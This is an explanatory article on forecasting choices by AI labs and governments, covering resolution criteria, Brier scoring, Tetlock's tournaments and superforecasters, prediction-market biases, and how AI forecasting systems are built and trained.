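# Forecasting What AI Developers and Governments Will Do

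## What does it mean to forecast a choice by an AI lab or a government?

Researchers use "forecast" to mean a stated probability that a future event will happen. Meteorologists were giving percentage chances of rain by the early twentieth century, and from the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected predictions about politics and economics to see which came true. A newer branch of this work is about decisions on artificial intelligence by AI companies, usually called labs, and by governments. Labs decide when to release models and whether to keep their safety promises. Governments decide what to restrict and which chips and software can be exported.

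Forecasters might ask whether an AI lab will release its next model by a certain date, whether a lab will keep a promise to pause if its models become dangerous, or whether a government will tighten its rules on exporting AI chips.

People have already forecast versions of all three. On Metaculus, a website where volunteers post probabilities, 393 people forecast *Will OpenAI announce a GPT-5 AI model in 2025?* (2025), and the answer turned out to be yes that August. Another 85 forecast Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing* (2024) and put the chance of a pause before 2026 at 2.5%. The RAND Forecasting Initiative, a programme at the American nonprofit research institute RAND, asked about chip exports in *Will the United States implement new or expanded export controls*. The crowd's final forecast was 5%, and no qualifying controls came.

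### Turning a worry into a question

The question "Will the United States tighten chip exports?" is too vague to score. It gives no deadline or baseline for comparison, and it leaves unclear whether an announcement counts or the rule must be in force. Forecasters settle these details in advance with resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding whether the event counts as having happened.

RAND's criteria show how much a forecasting question has to specify. The new control had to take effect between 1 May and 31 December 2025. It had to cover advanced chips, access to AI computing through the cloud, or model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model), and it had to go beyond the rules the government had issued that January. It had to apply broadly, not just to a single country or company. An official announcement, the Federal Register or the export regulations had to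 confirm it. Anyone using the 5% needs to know that a harsh new rule directed only at China would not have counted, although most newspapers would have called it a tightening.

In November 2025 the programme posted a second question, RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the United States government implement new or expanded export controls* (2025), with stricter criteria. The rule had to be legally enforceable. An executive order that directly imposed restrictions would count, but one that only called for a study would not. A rule with an effective date inside the window would count even if enforcement came later. There was good reason for this care, because a rule could remain on the books without being enforced. In May 2025 the Trump administration had said it would not enforce the previous administration's main rule on AI exports, but by late October it had not completed the formal repeal.

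Questions about model releases also have loopholes. Polymarket, an online betting exchange, ran a contract on OpenAI's next major model. Under its terms, which appear in Orrery's *Will GPT-6 be released by December 31, 2026?*, an open beta counts as a release, but a closed beta or anything called GPT-5.5 does not.

Pauses are harder to define. *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs*, a play-money market that follows the Metaculus question, requires a lab to announce that it is pausing all training runs above some size and to cite safety. The length of the pause does not matter, so a one-day pause announced on safety grounds would count, but an unannounced six-month pause would not. The terms also don't measure whether a lab keeps its promises. If a lab had promised to pause under certain conditions but kept training when they arrived, the question would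 resolve No, just as it would if the conditions had never arrived. Solflare's *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons* has looser terms, and a pause in any AI training or development at any of four companies before 2027 is enough. Its price implied a 13% probability. Some of the gap between 2.5% on the first question and 13% on the second must come from the wording and some from the later deadline, but how much comes from each can't be worked out from the two numbers alone.

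Even professional question writers make mistakes. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) estimate that Metaculus has had to annul about 8% of its questions. One of their own questions became unanswerable because a government shutdown stopped collection of the data needed to resolve it.

### Probability, calibration and the Brier score

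If a forecaster gives an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, the forecast wasn't necessarily wrong, because it left a 30% chance of that outcome. Checking the forecaster's probabilities takes many forecasts. The forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities.

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which goes back to Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. Brier worked at the US Weather Bureau, where forecasters faced a temptation to shade their forecasts to suit whatever scoring system their superiors used. He wanted a score that would leave them no reason to. In the form now common for yes-or-no questions, one writes the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, subtracts it from the stated probability, and squares the difference. Lower is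 better. A forecast of 70% on an event that happens scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. On an event that does not happen it scores (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. Someone who always says 50% gets 0.25 every time. (Brier's original version adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2 and gives numbers twice as large.)

A little algebra shows why honesty pays. If the true probability is p and the forecaster states q, the expected score is

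p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The forecaster cannot control the first term on the right. The second term is smallest, at zero, when q equals p. If the true probability is 70%, the average penalty is 0.21 for a forecast of 70%, 0.25 for 50%, and 0.30 for 100%.

Brier advised forecasters who know nothing special about the case at hand to state the long-run frequency of rain. Forecasters now call this the base rate, meaning how often events of the same kind have happened before. Joseph Matveyenko, who had the best accuracy in a small RAND tournament, described the same first step in RAND's *Forecasting Best Practices*, starting from historical data and building models on top. Even a crude base rate can be useful. Bosse and colleagues noticed that when a large institution announces a plan, questions about whether it will carry out the plan within three months almost always resolve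 No, because large institutions are slow. Forecasters can apply this pattern when a ministry promises a new AI rule. But many of the relevant events in AI have few precedents, so a forecaster has to choose which older events to count as the same kind.

A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without being informative. About 29% of the questions in Bosse and colleagues' test resolved Yes, so a forecaster who answered 29% to every question would have been perfectly calibrated and scored about 0.21, where lower is better. To do better, a forecaster must give high probabilities to the events that happen and low ones to those that do not. Bosse and colleagues break the score down as calibration error, minus a term for how well the forecasts separate the two groups, plus a fixed term that depends only on the base rate. The best model they tested had a calibration error of 0.013 and a separation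 term of 0.085, for a total score of 0.134. Its calibration was slightly worse than that of the 29% forecaster, so its whole advantage came from separating the two groups.

Squared probabilities are hard to read, so Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds propose the Brier Index in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*. The index is one minus the square root of the Brier score, written as a percentage. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 50%, and a perfect forecaster scores 100%.

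The 5% forecast on chip exports was the crowd's last before that question closed. A low forecast gets easier to make as a deadline approaches and nothing has happened, so a final forecast is weak evidence of what the same crowd could have predicted eight months earlier.

### Why one outcome says so little

If one forecaster gives an event a 5% chance, another gives it 30%, and it does not happen, the first gets the better score. But 30% may still have been the better estimate, since we can observe only whether the event happened, not how probable it was.

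MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, calculates how many questions it takes for a difference in skill to outweigh luck. If every event has a 50% chance of happening, a perfect forecaster says 50% each time and always scores 0.25. A worse forecaster who says 60% each time scores 0.16 or 0.36 with equal chance, which averages 0.26. That is 0.01 worse per question, while luck moves each score by 0.10 in either direction. Averaging over 100 questions divides the typical effect of luck by ten, the square root of 100, to 0.01, which is as large as the difference in skill. The worse forecaster still wins about 16% of the time over 100 questions, and about 2% of the time over 400.

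Simulations also suggest that it takes many questions to tell which of two forecasters is better. *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World* (Bosse, 2023) compared a perfect forecaster with noisier copies. Even with 100 questions and a fairly large gap in skill, a standard statistical test would detect the gap less than half the time. *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale*, from FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters, estimates that telling a good forecaster from a great one takes at least 1,000 hard questions.

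These calculations assume that the questions are independent, which questions about politics rarely are. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a gambler who in 2023 picks a winner for the next US presidential election and answers every question about 2025 as though that guess were certain. Half the time the guess is right, and the gambler may then rank first, above someone who gave honest probabilities throughout. A dozen questions about American chip policy could easily depend on one change of mind in the White House, and would then provide closer to one question's worth of evidence than twelve.

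By this standard, the record on AI decisions is thin. The archive of the RAND Forecasting Initiative, now closed, has 298 scored questions from seven seasons, and they cover geopolitics, technology and policy in general.

### The kinds of forecaster

Forecasts of these choices have traditionally come from expert analysts such as intelligence officers, trade lawyers, academics and journalists who cover the labs. They know the subject, but few of them check how accurate their forecasts were. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, recounts that when Tetlock scored the forecasts of specialists, they barely beat chance.

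Superforecasters are people who have consistently ranked near the top for accuracy in forecasting tournaments. Tetlock popularised the word in a 2015 book with Dan Gardner. The label is based on track record, so a superforecaster may know little about semiconductors before forecasting a question about them.

Platforms such as Metaculus pool many people's probabilities, and there is a mathematical reason to do so. If one person says 60% and another says 80%, and the event happens, their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.04 (lower is better), which average 0.10, while their average forecast of 70% scores 0.09. MacKay notes that the averaged forecast always does at least as well as the average forecaster, though it need not beat the best one.

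A prediction market pools opinions by letting traders buy and sell contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it does not. Le (2026) recounts in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* that contracts traded near 62 cents on the evening of the 2024 US presidential election. News reports commonly treat such a price as a 62% chance. A trader who believes the chance is 70% expects to get back 70 cents for every 62 spent, so they buy, which pushes the price up. Traders who think the chance is below 62% sell, and the price settles where buying and selling balance.

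That balance need not equal the true probability, or even the average belief, because traders differ in their appetite for risk. Le compared prices with outcomes over 353 million trades on Polymarket and its rival Kalshi, and found that political prices were too close to 50%. On Kalshi, a political contract at 70 cents a week before the deadline corresponded to a chance of about 83%. Very low prices may be too high. In *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026) calculated what Polymarket purchases would have earned if buyers had held them to the end. Contracts bought below 10 cents lost 6.3% when each contract counted equally, which suggests that buyers paid too much for unlikely events. But when they first grouped related contracts into events, the loss became a gain of 4.1%. A price of 3 cents on a drastic government action is therefore probably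 somewhat too high, but there is no fixed correction.

An AI forecasting system is a language model, usually with search tools and a fixed procedure, that assigns probabilities to future events. One system from the company Cassi AI breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, filters it, collects forecasts from several models and uses another model to evaluate their reasoning. The best of these systems have probably matched superforecasters on one major test, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) compares probabilities from experts, the Metaculus community and three AI systems on live political questions.

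### How a choice differs from a storm

Forecasting a choice by a lab or government requires guessing at the reasons of the people who run it, whereas Brier's weather forecasters dealt with air pressure and humidity. These people also have secrets, such as test results, budgets or a launch date already set; Solflare's terms for the pause contract bar anyone with material non-public information from trading. They try to predict their rivals' moves while their rivals try to predict theirs. They may also read the forecast and act differently because of it.

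### Who wants these forecasts

Governments are the longest-standing customers for forecasts. The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence* urged the office that oversees American intelligence agencies to resume crowd forecasting to complement its analysts. RAND (2025) described its programme as a way to inform policy decisions. For example, an official drafting a chip rule would want to know whether allied countries will adopt a similar one, since buyers could otherwise go elsewhere.

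A lab deciding whether to launch now or spend another month on safety testing wants to know when its competitors will release. Philanthropic funders of AI safety need to work out where their money will help, since a grant to help regulators carry out a law does little good if the law never passes. One such funder, Coefficient Giving, paid for the question-writing research by Bosse and colleagues. Investors want to know about export licences before they buy shares in a chip maker, and some have built their own forecasting tools. The system in *AIA Forecaster* (2025), for example, comes from a laboratory at the investment firm Bridgewater.

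Most of these people have a decision to make, so a plain probability is only partly useful to them. They need a conditional forecast, which is the probability of an event if another event or action occurs. For example, a lab might compare the chance that a rival delays its model if the lab delays its own with the chance that the rival delays if the lab does not. Such forecasts are harder to check because only one of the two conditions happens.

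## What did geopolitical forecasting tournaments show about predicting governments?

Most of the evidence on how well people predict governments comes from two projects that Tetlock led. In the first, he scored the forecasts of professional experts for about twenty years. In the second, which began in 2011, he and his colleagues competed in a tournament run by an American intelligence research agency and tested ways to make forecasters more accurate. Neither project was about AI, but many of the questions were of a familiar kind, about whether a government would take a particular action by a certain date.

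### Tetlock's experts

As a young psychologist during the Cold War, Tetlock sat on a committee where renowned specialists made confident predictions about the Soviet Union that contradicted one another. He decided to measure how accurate experts' predictions were. According to *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019), he collected 82,361 probability estimates from 284 experts, who averaged more than twelve years in their specialties.

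Questions typically offered three possible answers. Collins, in *Expert Political Judgment*, gives the example of whether a government will lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election. The expert divided ten points among the three answers. Because each prediction contained three estimates, other accounts give the total as about 28,000 predictions. Some predictions were for as far as five years ahead. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, recall that experts in 1988 had to predict whether apartheid would end without violence, whether a coup would remove Gorbachev, and whether the United States would go to war in the Persian Gulf.

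According to Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, the average expert barely beat chance and did slightly worse than simple rules that always predicted more of the same. These rules project the present situation or the recent trend forward, so they require no knowledge of the country's politics.

The average covers experts with two different styles of thinking. Tetlock called experts who explained events with one big theory "hedgehogs" and those who drew on many smaller ideas "foxes". The foxes were less overconfident and more accurate.

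Tetlock's study is evidence that deep specialisation adds little to general expertise, at least over several years. It does not show that amateurs predict politics as well as experts do, though people often cite it as proof of that. After writing *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a review for the research consultancy Arb, technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb (2022) went back to Tetlock's book and found that the "dilettantes" who did about as well as the specialists were themselves experts, forecasting outside their own fields. Undergraduates did far worse than either group. The study leaves open how well a skilled amateur would do.

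### The ACE tournament

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) funds research for the American intelligence agencies. From 2010 to 2015 it ran a programme called Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) to find better ways of collecting and combining forecasts. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (2021) describes how several research groups each built a platform, recruited forecasters and worked on the same questions. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the winning group, the Good Judgment Project. The tournament drew more than 25,000 forecasters, who made well over a million predictions (Schoemaker and Tetlock, 2016, *Superforecasting*).

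IARPA chose the questions, so the research groups could not pick ones that suited them. Of the 199 questions in the first two years, 150 were yes-or-no, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear device between 9 January and 1 April 2012, or whether Moody's would downgrade Greek government debt by the end of November 2011. Others offered several answers, such as four date ranges for the departure of Iraq's prime minister. A few required conditional forecasts. For example, forecasters predicted whether North Korea would carry out another nuclear test if a UN committee added names to its sanctions list, and whether it would if the committee did not.

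A typical question stayed open for a little over three months. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that IARPA tried to avoid questions with obvious answers, aiming for ones where a reasonable forecast would lie between 10% and 90%.

The Good Judgment Project used the tournament as an experiment, randomly assigning 2,246 people to different conditions in the first year (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014, *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*). Some got no training, some got a lesson in imagining alternative scenarios, and others got a lesson in probability, which taught them to start from base rates, average several estimates and beware of overconfidence. Each lesson took about 45 minutes. The researchers also varied how much contact forecasters had with one another. Some worked alone, some worked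 alone but could see the crowd's forecasts, some discussed questions in online teams, and some traded in a prediction market.

For the second year, the researchers put the top 2% of the first year's forecasters into five elite teams of twelve. These 60 people were the original superforecasters.

The participants were amateurs in that forecasting was not their job, but all had at least a bachelor's degree and almost two thirds had some postgraduate training. They had also volunteered to take two hours of tests before they could start.

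### How large were the gains?

The second-year scores for questions that stayed open at least a month show the effects of each method and of time. ACE used Brier's original 0-to-2 scale, which doubles the usual scores, so a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.50.

| Forecasters, year 2 | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, probability training | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
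| In teams, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| In teams, probability training | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| In elite teams (superforecasters) | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

A 45-minute training lesson improved forecasts modestly, and the benefit surprisingly lasted the whole season. Working in a team helped more. The superforecasters' error was about half that of untrained individuals even in the first week.

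Much of the superforecasters' lead came from distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not. They were also willing to make fine distinctions between probabilities. Intelligence analysts often express probabilities in a few broad verbal categories, and *Value of Precision* (2017) shows that rounding forecasts into such categories consistently reduces accuracy. *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (Martin, 2026) cites figures from later work on the same data, in which ordinary forecasters needed about six categories to avoid a serious loss of accuracy and superforecasters needed about eleven. A government official who hears only that a new export rule is "unlikely" therefore loses useful precision.

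### Did the skill last?

The abstract of *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that the first year's leaders maintained their accuracy two years in a row. If they had simply been lucky, they would have fallen back towards the average in the second year. According to AI Impacts, about 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next.

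But the researchers changed the superforecasters' working conditions when they selected them. Members of the elite teams had eleven capable teammates and worked much harder, making an average of 7.8 predictions per question, compared with 1.6 in the regular teams. The second-year results therefore can't show how the same 60 people would have done if their conditions had stayed the same.

Evidence from the ordinary participants avoids part of this problem. Mellers and colleagues (2015) studied 743 people who forecast in both years, excluding the elite teams. They picked the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters after the first 25 questions closed, and tracked them through the remaining 174. The gap between the groups persisted for two years and averaged more than half a standard deviation. Some of the gap could still reflect training and teamwork, because the researchers trained only some participants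 and put only some in teams, but luck alone would not produce it.

The strongest predictor of a forecaster's accuracy was how often they updated their forecasts. Update frequency had a correlation of −0.49 with the Brier score (negative because lower scores are better), compared with −0.22 each for intelligence and political knowledge. The effect of updating disappeared when the researchers scored only each person's first forecast on a question. Frequent updaters did better largely because they kept up with the news, so they would be less useful to someone who needs a single forecast today to use six months from now.

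### Combining the forecasts

The Good Judgment Project won by using a formula to combine many people's probabilities into one. Martin describes a published version of the formula and tests it on 694,442 forecasts by 9,480 people on 303 yes-or-no questions over all four years.

The formula first drops the oldest 28% of forecasts on a question. It then takes a weighted average of the rest,

p̄ = Σ(wᵢ pᵢ) / Σwᵢ,

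where pᵢ is one person's probability and wᵢ is that person's weight. The weight is the product of two numbers, one for past accuracy and one for how often the person has updated on this question. Both run from 0.1 to 1, so a forecaster at the bottom on both counts has a hundredth of the influence of one at the top.

The last step pushes the average away from 50%, which forecasters call extremizing:

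p̂ = p̄ᵃ / (p̄ᵃ + (1 − p̄)ᵃ), with a = 1.5.

An average of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. Raising 4 to the power 1.5 gives 8, and odds of 8 to 1 are a probability of 89%. The same calculation turns an average of 20% into 11% and leaves 50% unchanged.

Pushing the average forecast toward 0% or 100% can be justified, even though most individual forecasters in the tournament were somewhat overconfident, because forecasters know different things. Suppose ten people each have a separate piece of evidence that Greece will leave the eurozone, and each says 70%. Someone who had all ten pieces would be much surer than 70%, yet the plain average stays at 70%. But if all ten had read the same newspaper article, they would share only one piece of evidence, and pushing the average would make the forecast too extreme. Anyone using the formula for AI policy should check whether the forecasters have separate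 evidence, since a whole crowd may be relying on one leaked draft of a rule.

In Martin's test, the formula correctly gave a higher probability 98.5% of the time to a case that turned out Yes than to one that turned out No. More elaborate statistical models reached 94% at best. The test measures only ranking, so it does not show whether the probabilities were well calibrated. It also counts every forecast separately, which gives popular questions more weight.

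### Markets, and analysts with secrets

The project also ran prediction markets on the same questions. In a class that Edge (2015) published, Tetlock said that ordinary teams and markets did about equally well, while the superforecaster teams did much better. Researchers who looked at a wider set of studies conclude that well-combined polls beat markets when trading is thin. This may not hold for today's large betting exchanges, which have far more traders than the markets in these studies did.

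The best-known result of the tournament is that superforecasters were 30% more accurate than intelligence analysts who could read classified material. It became public through a leak to the *Washington Post* columnist David Ignatius in 2013. The supporting numbers come from an unpublished 2015 paper by Seth Goldstein and others, which compared the Good Judgment Project with the Intelligence Community Prediction Market, an internal exchange where people with security clearances bet points on world events. The analysts' market had an error score of 0.23, and the project's best formula had a score of 0.15, about 35% lower.

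technicalities and colleagues object that this compares two methods as well as two groups of people. The project's own prediction market did about as well as the analysts' market. A plain average of the project's forecasters did notably worse than the analysts. Only the weighted and extremized combination came out well ahead, and nobody knows how the analysts would have scored if someone had combined their forecasts the same way. The researchers also chose that formula after seeing how about twenty had performed, although they replied that several others came within 2% of it.

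The comparison also did not isolate superforecasters. *How generalizable is good judgment*, by members of the project, states that superforecasters beat the analysts by roughly 30%. But one reader of the Arb review pointed out that the winning formula drew on thousands of regular forecasters and a few dozen superforecasters. Good Judgment Inc, the company that grew out of the project, later confirmed that the paper had no superforecaster-only pool.

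It is also unclear how expert the analysts were. Christian Ruhl notes in a reply to technicalities and colleagues that a specialist on the Horn of Africa might have been betting on the price of the rouble, perhaps as a break from work. The review found only one study, also unpublished, that compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, and the forecasters' advantage was about 3%.

The evidence supports a narrower claim than the popular one, but it is still important. People using public information in a prediction market did about as well as people with security clearances in a similar market, so access to classified information gave no visible advantage on these questions.

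In another comparison, both sides had access to classified information. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market*, took 99 forecasts from 41 intelligence reports and posted them as questions on the analysts' internal prediction market. The reports expressed their forecasts in words, so five experienced analysts read them and estimated the probability each one implied. On average, the market's probabilities differed from the outcome by 0.302 and the reports' by 0.416. The market had newer information, but that does not seem to explain its lead, because the lead was smallest on the questions posted longest after the report came out.

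The weak point is the translation of the reports' words into numbers. The psychologist David Mandel objected that the better the readers were at forecasting, the more accurate the probabilities they extracted from the reports, with a correlation of 0.98 across the five readers. Some of the reports' apparent error may therefore have come from the readers.

Analysts did better in another study, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2017), which examined 2,013 of their forecasts whose verbal probabilities could be coded as numbers. The forecasts were very well calibrated and separated events from non-events well. If anything, the analysts were underconfident. The case for crowds therefore depends less on analysts forecasting badly than on crowds being cheap, fast and easy to score. American agencies have nonetheless made negligible use of crowd forecasts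 in their reporting, which Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) treat as a puzzle given how well the programmes performed.

### Adding machines

IARPA's later Hybrid Forecasting Competition paired people with statistical models. A model can project oil prices or monthly conflict deaths from past figures, for hundreds of questions at once, while people can interpret a minister's speech. One competing system, SAGE, was more accurate when it included the models' forecasts than when it used people's forecasts alone. But statistical models need past figures, and none exist for a government's first restriction on exporting AI model weights.

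Later work explains when combining people and machines should help. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a simple rule for yes-or-no judgments. A person and an AI answer independently. If they agree, their answer is final, and if they disagree, a second person decides. Suppose each person is right 70% of the time, the AI is right 80% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. The first person and the AI are both right 56% of the time and disagree 38% of the time. The second person settles 70% of the disagreements correctly, which brings the total to about 83%, compared with 80% for the AI alone and 78% for a majority vote among three people.

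The gain shrinks if people and machines make the same mistakes. In six real datasets, two of them on geopolitical forecasting, the rule improved on three-person votes by up to 10 percentage points and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgments. But the rule produces only a yes or no, and a funder or official deciding how to prepare for a new chip regulation would usually want a probability.

### What carries over to AI policy?

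Some of the tournament questions closely resemble questions about AI policy because they asked what people would decide, such as whether North Korea's leaders would test a bomb or a rating agency would downgrade a country's debt. Others asked about things nobody decides, such as the price of Brent crude or the number of bird flu cases in China. Many questions combined the two. For example, whether Bashar al-Assad would remain president of Syria depended on his own choices, his generals' loyalty and the course of a war.

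In their two papers, Mellers and her colleagues did not count how many of the 199 questions were about deliberate decisions, or score those questions separately. In 2015 they sorted the questions by format, region and length, and found that the same people tended to do well across all the categories. This is indirect evidence that the skill extends to decisions as well. The researchers published the question list, so someone could do the count.

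Everyone earned a large part of their score by expecting the usual outcome. In Martin's data, the rarer answer made up about 20% of observations. Someone who gave it a 20% chance every time would have scored 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, or 0.32 on the tournament's 0-to-2 scale. The average participant in the first two years scored 0.30, and uniform guessing would have scored 0.53. By this rough comparison, anyone who knew how often such events happen could have achieved about nine tenths of the average participant's improvement over guessing. In the first week of a question, the superforecasters were the only group in either year to beat 0.32, and someone with the same knowledge could have achieved about three quarters of their improvement over guessing.

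These fractions are approximate. The two sets of questions only partly overlap, and nobody knew the 20% figure in advance. The rarer answer also does not always mean change, since a Yes on Assad meant that he stayed. But the intelligence reports suggest the same pattern. Only about 18 of the 99 events that Stastny and Lehner took from them happened. Someone who said 0% to everything would have had an average error of 0.18, lower than that of the market or the reports. (Average error favors extreme forecasts, so this does not make 0% an honest probability.) The analysts had written about these events because they seemed worth worrying about, and they overestimated how many would happen.

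Forecasters who habitually expect no change do badly when change comes, which is when some users most need a good forecast. In September 2011, forecasters were asked whether a clash involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill anyone by the end of the year. The best forecasters started near 20%, the base rate for a four-month period, and sensibly lowered their estimates as quiet weeks went by. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. The trained teams scored 1.44 on that question, about what a constant forecast of 15% would have scored, and untrained individuals did slightly better at 1.31. A forecaster with an excellent average score could still fail to warn a chip maker of a sudden export ban.

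Accuracy also fell quickly the further ahead people forecast. The superforecasters' error was more than three times as large in the first week of a question as in the last. In the 2014 paper, Mellers and colleagues report that forecasts of 100% were right only about 70% of the time in the first fifth of a question's life, against about 90% in the final fifth. Part of this improvement comes from the deadline drawing near. Questions also closed as soon as the event occurred, so the last week sometimes included visible signs that it was coming.

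Most ACE questions looked less than a year ahead, so the results are relevant to whether a government will issue an AI rule by December, but much less relevant to what it will do in 2030. Tetlock's experts, who sometimes forecast five years ahead, were close to chance in accuracy. The two projects differed in people, questions and methods, so their results shouldn't be combined to estimate how accuracy changes with the time horizon, but neither suggests that people who forecast well three months ahead can do so five years ahead.

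IARPA preferred questions with probabilities between 10% and 90%, which further limits what we can conclude from its tournaments. The crowd forecasts of 2.5% for a training pause and 5% for new American export controls fall outside that range. Showing that a crowd can distinguish 2% from 5% would take hundreds of questions about similarly unlikely events.

The tournament forecasters also had unusually good conditions for learning. They attempted an average of 121 questions each over two years and saw their scores after each question closed. AI policy offers fewer questions, and specialist knowledge may count for more. Mellers and colleagues (2015) give the example of a UN vote on recognising a Palestinian state. A newcomer might see a majority in favour and expect recognition soon, while someone familiar with the institution would know how members can delay a vote. Rules on chip exports also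 involve procedures that could mislead a newcomer. Some researchers suspected, with only 40% confidence, that expertise pays off more in complex fields such as machine learning.

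## How do AI forecasting systems work, and how good are they?

Hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, but an AI forecasting system takes minutes. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a trial of FutureSearch's system. Alexander asked how likely it was that Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. The system gave a probability of 7% and cited 212 sources, which took five minutes and cost $8. A system from another company, Preseen, gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. This agreement is only weak evidence of accuracy, since two AI systems can run on similar language models and read the same web pages.

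### From a question to a probability

To forecast whether the United States will issue a new rule on chip exports by the end of the year, a system must first work out what to look up. Cassi's system has a language model break the question into smaller ones and write search queries. The smaller questions might be whether a draft rule exists and whether Congress is pressing for one. Bridgewater's system, which *AIA Forecaster* describes in detail, instead uses ten "agents", separate runs of a language model with a search tool. Each agent chooses its own searches and can base the next one on what the last one found. For example, an agent that reads about a draft rule can then look up how long such drafts usually take to become final.

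A language model knows little about events after its training data end, so search matters most for recent news. On 27 June 2025, for example, Elon Musk announced that the AI model Grok 4 would come out just after 4 July. The prediction market price for a 2025 release jumped to 95–99%, and a system without search would have missed the reason. Bridgewater's researchers tested their system on 64 live prediction markets that closed in August 2025. Its Brier score was 0.100 with search and 0.361 without. The score without search was worse than the 0.25 that a forecaster would get by always answering 50%.

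Many of the pages a search returns are old or irrelevant, so Cassi's system filters them first. *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) introduced the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster, which keeps a short running summary instead of a growing collection of articles. The summary contains a probability, a confidence level, the main evidence on each side and the questions still open. The probability starts at 50%, and the model rewrites the summary after each search, for up to ten steps. Removing the summary lowered the system's score on the Brier Index, where higher is better, by 3.0 points, and removing search lowered it by 4.6 points.

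The same model can give quite different answers to the same question, because its output is partly random and its early searches affect its later ones. Murphy's system forecast five times whether the website WorldAtlas would show the "Gulf of America" by July 2025, and its probabilities had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. In one attempt, the system found that the site uses fixed map images, which would not update automatically, and lowered its probability. Averaging several attempts reduces this noise for the same reason that averaging people's forecasts does, and most of the benefit comes from the first five or so.

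The system then has to combine the attempts into one forecast. Bridgewater's researchers first had a language model read all ten and write its own forecast, but this did worse than a plain average because the model gave too much weight to outliers. They had more success with a supervisor model that lists the agents' disagreements, such as over the right base rate, and runs new searches to settle them. The supervisor's answer replaces the average only when the supervisor has high confidence in the change.

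The last step is calibration. The researchers found that their models gave forecasts too close to 50%, such as 60% when 85% was warranted. They corrected this with the formula the Good Judgment Project used to push its averages away from 50%, but with an exponent of about 1.73 instead of 1.5. This changes a forecast of 70% to 81%, and one of 30% to 19%.

The table shows how Bridgewater's system scored at different stages on 498 questions that superforecasters had also answered.

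| Version | Brier score |
|---|---|
| No search | 0.123 |
| One forecast, with search | 0.118 |
| Average of ten forecasts | 0.114 |
| With supervisor | 0.113 |
| Full system, with calibration | 0.108 |
| Superforecasters (median) | 0.111 |

The system is ahead of the superforecasters only after calibration. The same correction would have helped the superforecasters too, but the system still came out slightly ahead when the researchers chose the correction's exponent to suit the superforecasters best.

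Other builders skip some of these steps. Cassi does not calibrate its forecasts because it finds that current models are already well calibrated. Calibration also made little difference to Murphy's system. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds report in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that the AI company xAI simply gave its Grok model the question and some search and programming tools, ran it eight times and averaged the results. In early 2026, this method tied with Cassi's elaborate pipeline. For questions from prediction platforms, Cassi adds a step in which a language model reviews any large difference between its forecast and the market price and may adjust the forecast. This step improved Cassi's Brier score by nearly 0.01.

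### Training on resolved questions

Builders can also train the language model itself to forecast, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. They collect questions that resolved after the model's original training data ends. The model attempts each question several times, writing out its reasoning and a probability. A program scores each probability against the outcome, so nobody has to judge whether the reasoning was sound. Training then makes the reasoning that led to better scores more likely.

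If one attempt gives an event an 80% chance, another gives it 40%, and the event happens, their Brier penalties are 0.04 and 0.36. Training reinforces the first attempt, even if the event was a fluke and 40% was the better estimate. Over thousands of questions the flukes largely cancel out, and because the Brier score rewards honest probabilities, training pushes the model towards them.

The forecasting company Mantic trained the open model gpt-oss-120b in this way. Its score on Metaculus questions from spring 2025 rose from 38.6 to 45.8 (higher is better), about level with Google's much more capable Gemini 3 Pro. But training on resolved questions does not guarantee an advantage over a market. Foresight-32B, which Lightning Rod Labs also trained on resolved questions, did no better on market questions in Murphy's tests than a program that just repeated the market price.

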